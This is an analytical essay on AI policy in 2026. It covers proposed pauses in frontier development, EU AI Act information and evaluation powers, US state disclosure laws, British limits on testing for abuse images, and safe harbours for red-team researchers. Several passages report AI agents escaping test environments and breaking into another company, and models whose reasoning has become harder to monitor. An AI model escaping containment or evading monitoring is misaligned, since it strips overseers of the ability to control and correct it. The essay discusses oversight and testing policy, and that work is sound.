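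In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up. Researchers had warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might become hard to monitor and control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the November delay and proposed principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research.

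This proposal is closer than a ban on training to what supporters of delay say they want, because people would have both a new model and time to study it before it helped build its successor. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, since the agency could change the limit as it learned more. But an exemption for safety research may be hard to apply because that research overlaps with general progress, as Belrose pointed out in 2023.

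Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this is far too little. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI to help them. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

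The 2026 pauses give some support to the case for a pause of several years. Several weeks were enough to repair many security flaws, but even after its August changes, Anthropic described alignment as "unsettled science" and said it still struggled to detect the most worrying behaviour before release. The pauses do not show that several years would be enough, or that researchers would make faster progress if development stopped.

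Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and because he believes developers can make AI safely. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies did not slow down, six weeks would use up about 12 to 23 percent of such a lead.

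Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects even to Amodei's limited version. He argues that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators under control, and he thinks rules for frontier companies would let the established ones keep out new rivals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These are serious objections to giving an agency so much power, but they concern politics and competition. Unlike Belrose's objection to the 2023 proposal, they would not show that researchers learn less during a slowdown.

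### What a legal pause would change

Outsiders cannot easily check these pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining its next model or will see when it begins. The best independent reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences. In those documents, Anthropic said the reason was to protect the model's weights from theft, whereas Amodei's essay also mentions alignment. tbreak reports that Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release".

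A pause required by law could include independent checks, but it might also remove some of the conditions that made the companies' pauses productive. OpenAI could use its strongest cybersecurity models to search for flaws. Anthropic could move well-paid engineers to safety work, and it continued to sell products that helped pay their salaries. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and its listing had raised more than $81 billion shortly before it announced the delay. A ban that covered sales or the use of existing models would leave a company with less money and fewer tools for safety research.

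Even a ban limited to training could lead a company's experts to leave if they expected it to last. Unlike the German power companies after the nuclear exit, OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to keep their experts working, because both planned to resume training and wanted to repair their systems first. A law that let a company resume training once it met clear safety conditions would give it more reason to keep its researchers than a ban with no conditions for lifting it.

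## Laws that require disclosure and laws that obstruct testing

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish about their break-ins and pauses. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand such information from the makers of general-purpose models, and several American states have also passed disclosure laws. Other laws obstruct testing by making it a crime or a legal risk to look for a model's faults.

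### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's main powers over these companies come from three articles of the AI Act. *Article 91* lets it ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

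Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so. It may do this if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, "including source code".

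Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

Article 91 is a disclosure rule, while Article 93 allows heavy regulation. Because disclosure under Article 91 can lead to regulation under Article 93, companies still have a reason to avoid documenting dangers. The fines for misleading answers do not punish a company for never having investigated a danger.

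These powers would not have solved all of Europe's problems with Claude Mythos. Article 92 exists to supervise developers, so it does not entitle ENISA to use a model to find flaws in European software. The Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, but Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. During the June export order, a European demand for access might have forced Anthropic to choose between being fined in Europe and breaking American law.

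### What the Commission has asked

The Commission first used the new powers in late August, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. About ten makers of the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model, so companies also learned what it expected of them.

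In its safety questions, the EU asked companies whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, how they use outside experts, and how they monitor models after release. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. Both companies also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the Office sent the two companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)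 relays a report that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has not published the replies, so the public has learned little from them. The most informative statement so far came from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who spoke to journalists in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

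Any duty to report is seriously limited by what companies notice. Anthropic could not have reported its earliest break-in before anyone there noticed it. But a reporting requirement can also prompt a company to look for incidents, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do. A company that must tell a regulator how many incidents it has had, and faces a fine for an incomplete answer, has a reason to search its old records.

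On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply to the break-ins, because they happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. However, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes, and a model that attacks a real company is at least operating outside the laboratory.

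A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a similar answer. The Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but it thinks the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has ruled on any of these readings.

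If the lawyers are right, the Commission will know least about a model while its developer is testing it with reduced safeguards. The official's reading avoids this, but it adds to the legal risk of testing for dangerous abilities, which could discourage some tests. A developer that has to run them anyway is more likely to respond by improving containment.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because of the word "solely", a university that builds a model with a company that intends to sell it may not qualify. Posting a model for anyone to download may also count as placing it on the market, even if the purpose is to let other scientists check the work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions often do not fit how AI researchers work.

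Both exemptions concern duties under the Act, and neither gives a researcher the right to examine a company's model.

### American state laws

Winter and Bullock distinguish *transparency* requirements, which make a company publish information, from *reporting* requirements, which make it give information to a government agency. Anyone can study published information, but companies will put trade secrets and details of dangerous abilities only in a confidential report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes both kinds of requirement. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

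| Law | What it requires | What the public had learned by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and access to models on demand, and incident reports | That the Commission lacks an overall picture; it has not published the companies' replies |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and confidential incident reports | The frameworks, but no official summary of incidents |
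| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing yet, since the main duties start in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits | Nothing yet, since the audits start in 2028 |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The incident reports required by California's SB 53 may miss many incidents. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two of them, the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If AI agents broke into another company and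 hurt nobody, the incident would have to fit this fourth category, and whether it does is debatable. The law also keeps the reports confidential, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, beginning in 2027.

Winter and Bullock point out that the published frameworks resemble the policies the leading companies were already producing voluntarily, so they have added less knowledge than one might expect. But a company can now break the law by departing from its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only under further conditions. The group needed only public documents to make its accusation.

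Unlike the other state laws, the Illinois audits could check whether the companies' statements are true. Winter and Bullock want audits to cover both whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. An auditor who looked only at compliance could approve a company that carried out a poor plan.

### When a test is a crime

British law on child abuse images can unintentionally prevent testing. It is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and the law treats a realistic computer-generated image much like a photograph. A legitimate reason is a defence to a charge of possessing such an image, but not of making one.

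A tester who asked an AI model for these images to see whether it would produce them therefore acted lawfully if the model refused, but might have committed a serious offence if it complied. Developers could still search their training data or test related requests, but those methods give only indirect evidence of what a model would do, and the people most willing to test the models directly were criminals.

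In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. One likely tester was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. Its count of reports containing AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. The amendment also covered tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

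The same bill makes it an offence to possess an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, so Parliament was tightening the ban on harmful use while making an exception for study. A general exemption for "testing" would have been easier to write but would have given offenders an excuse. Under the narrower version, an academic without authorisation still cannot check what the authorised testers report. The change permits tests but does not require them, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted them to be compulsory.

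Before starting, a tester needs a law that lets ministers authorise the testing, and then an authorisation from them. The American rules on dangerous pathogens also require approval, but the abuse-image law was stricter because, until it was amended, no official could give approval.

### Testers without permission

For most other dangers, no criminal law forbids testing, but the company that owns the model can object. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined how leading AI companies treat outsiders who look for faults in their models. Company terms often prohibit what this research requires, such as trying to get harmful answers from a model. Researchers who do it anyway may lose their accounts or be sued, for example under laws against hacking or bypassing technical protections. Some companies run access programmes for researchers,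 but they choose who takes part.

The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account. The bans did not stop him from publishing his findings with the psychologist Gary Marcus in January 2024, but a doctoral student whose project depended on one account might have given up.

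Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws (a legal *safe harbour*), and to protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). Companies worry that malicious users would claim to be researchers, so under the proposal independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants. Researchers could also appeal against a suspension.

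These promises are voluntary, and the company that most needs outside scrutiny may be the least willing to make them. A legislature could require the same protection by law. Such regulation would increase knowledge without restricting training or release, and without it American researchers depend on company policy. An attempt to win part of this protection failed in October 2024, when the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this research from the law on bypassing technical protections. The Office thought that the main obstacles, such as suspended accounts, did not come from that law.

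Protecting testers does little good if nobody acts on what they find. The follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), notes that the same flaw often affects models from several companies. If a researcher tells only one of them, the others stay vulnerable. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it concerns. Software security already has similar arrangements, which took decades to develop.

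A safe harbour protects people who probe a model that is already on sale, but it does not give them access to models that companies withhold. Those are the models that ENISA and the British testers had trouble reaching in 2026.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Disclosure laws are popular partly because people who disagree about stricter rules can support them. These people still disagree about what governments should do before the evidence arrives.

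*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also produce evidence. Governments could encourage companies to evaluate models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms that occur in use, and protect outside researchers. Later rules could then be based on what these measures reveal. The American drug law of 1962 worked on the same principle.

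Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell support many of the same measures but are more suspicious of calls for evidence before regulation. Their main historical example is the tobacco industry, which for decades funded research and publicity to make the dangers of smoking look uncertain, then cited that uncertainty as a reason not to regulate. They think AI has a similar problem because the companies hold much of the evidence and influence what researchers study, so companies that investigate least benefit most from a high standard of proof. They compared seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, with their list of fifteen evidence-seeking measures and found that all seven could do substantially more.

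A government could follow either paper and begin by requiring disclosure. The papers differ more in emphasis than in their proposals, but the emphasis matters if the resulting reports are inconclusive. A reader of Bommasani and colleagues might then commission more studies, while Casper and colleagues would ask whether someone had an interest in leaving the question unresolved.

Winter and Bullock give more weight to the damage early rules can do. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home music recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. Another is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, and correcting the threshold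 would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition.

They think gathering information is cheap by comparison. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which developers would have reported their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. By Winter and Bullock's estimate, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it. (The estimate leaves out the cost of running the tests, though most of these companies run them anyway.)

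Their strategy depends on governments noticing in time that reports are no longer enough. They suggest rules that take effect only when a certain condition is met, much like the conditional pause proposed in 2023, but do not say what the condition should be. Waiting can also remove options, since a company might publish the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime.

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that an agency able to regulate will be tempted to regulate too much. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that a well-informed government can respond to an emergency with less drastic measures. The export order of June 2026, which cut off every user, partly supports their answer. Officials with tested procedures and agreed access might have found a narrower remedy. However, the order also shows that a government can take drastic action without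 much capacity.

### Who reads the reports

A common objection to disclosure is that a regulator cannot learn from documents it lacks the time or skill to read. In 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists to help the Office (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how far people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the Office can share material with them that it could not publish. But most of them have university jobs and cannot replace full-time staff.

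Published documents have many more readers, and a careful reader does not have to work for the Office to notice an important detail. Martino Lena found one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This makes the test more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. The choice is defensible, but another company could make the opposite one, which would mislead anyone comparing the two companies' scores.

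The same system card reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The Commission's November questions covered this subject. So even a small office can read selectively and ask companies about what it finds. It can also keep their answers, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer even if nobody noticed the problem when it arrived.

Checking whether the documents are true takes people who can repeat a test, which outside readers cannot do without access to the model. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. The objection about staff is therefore strong against a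 system that relies on confidential reports, but much weaker against one that also requires publication and independent tests.

Winter and Bullock propose a reserve of private experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency. They advise the EU to hire experts faster and to resist pressure to allocate the jobs by nationality. They estimate that Britain gives UK AISI roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.
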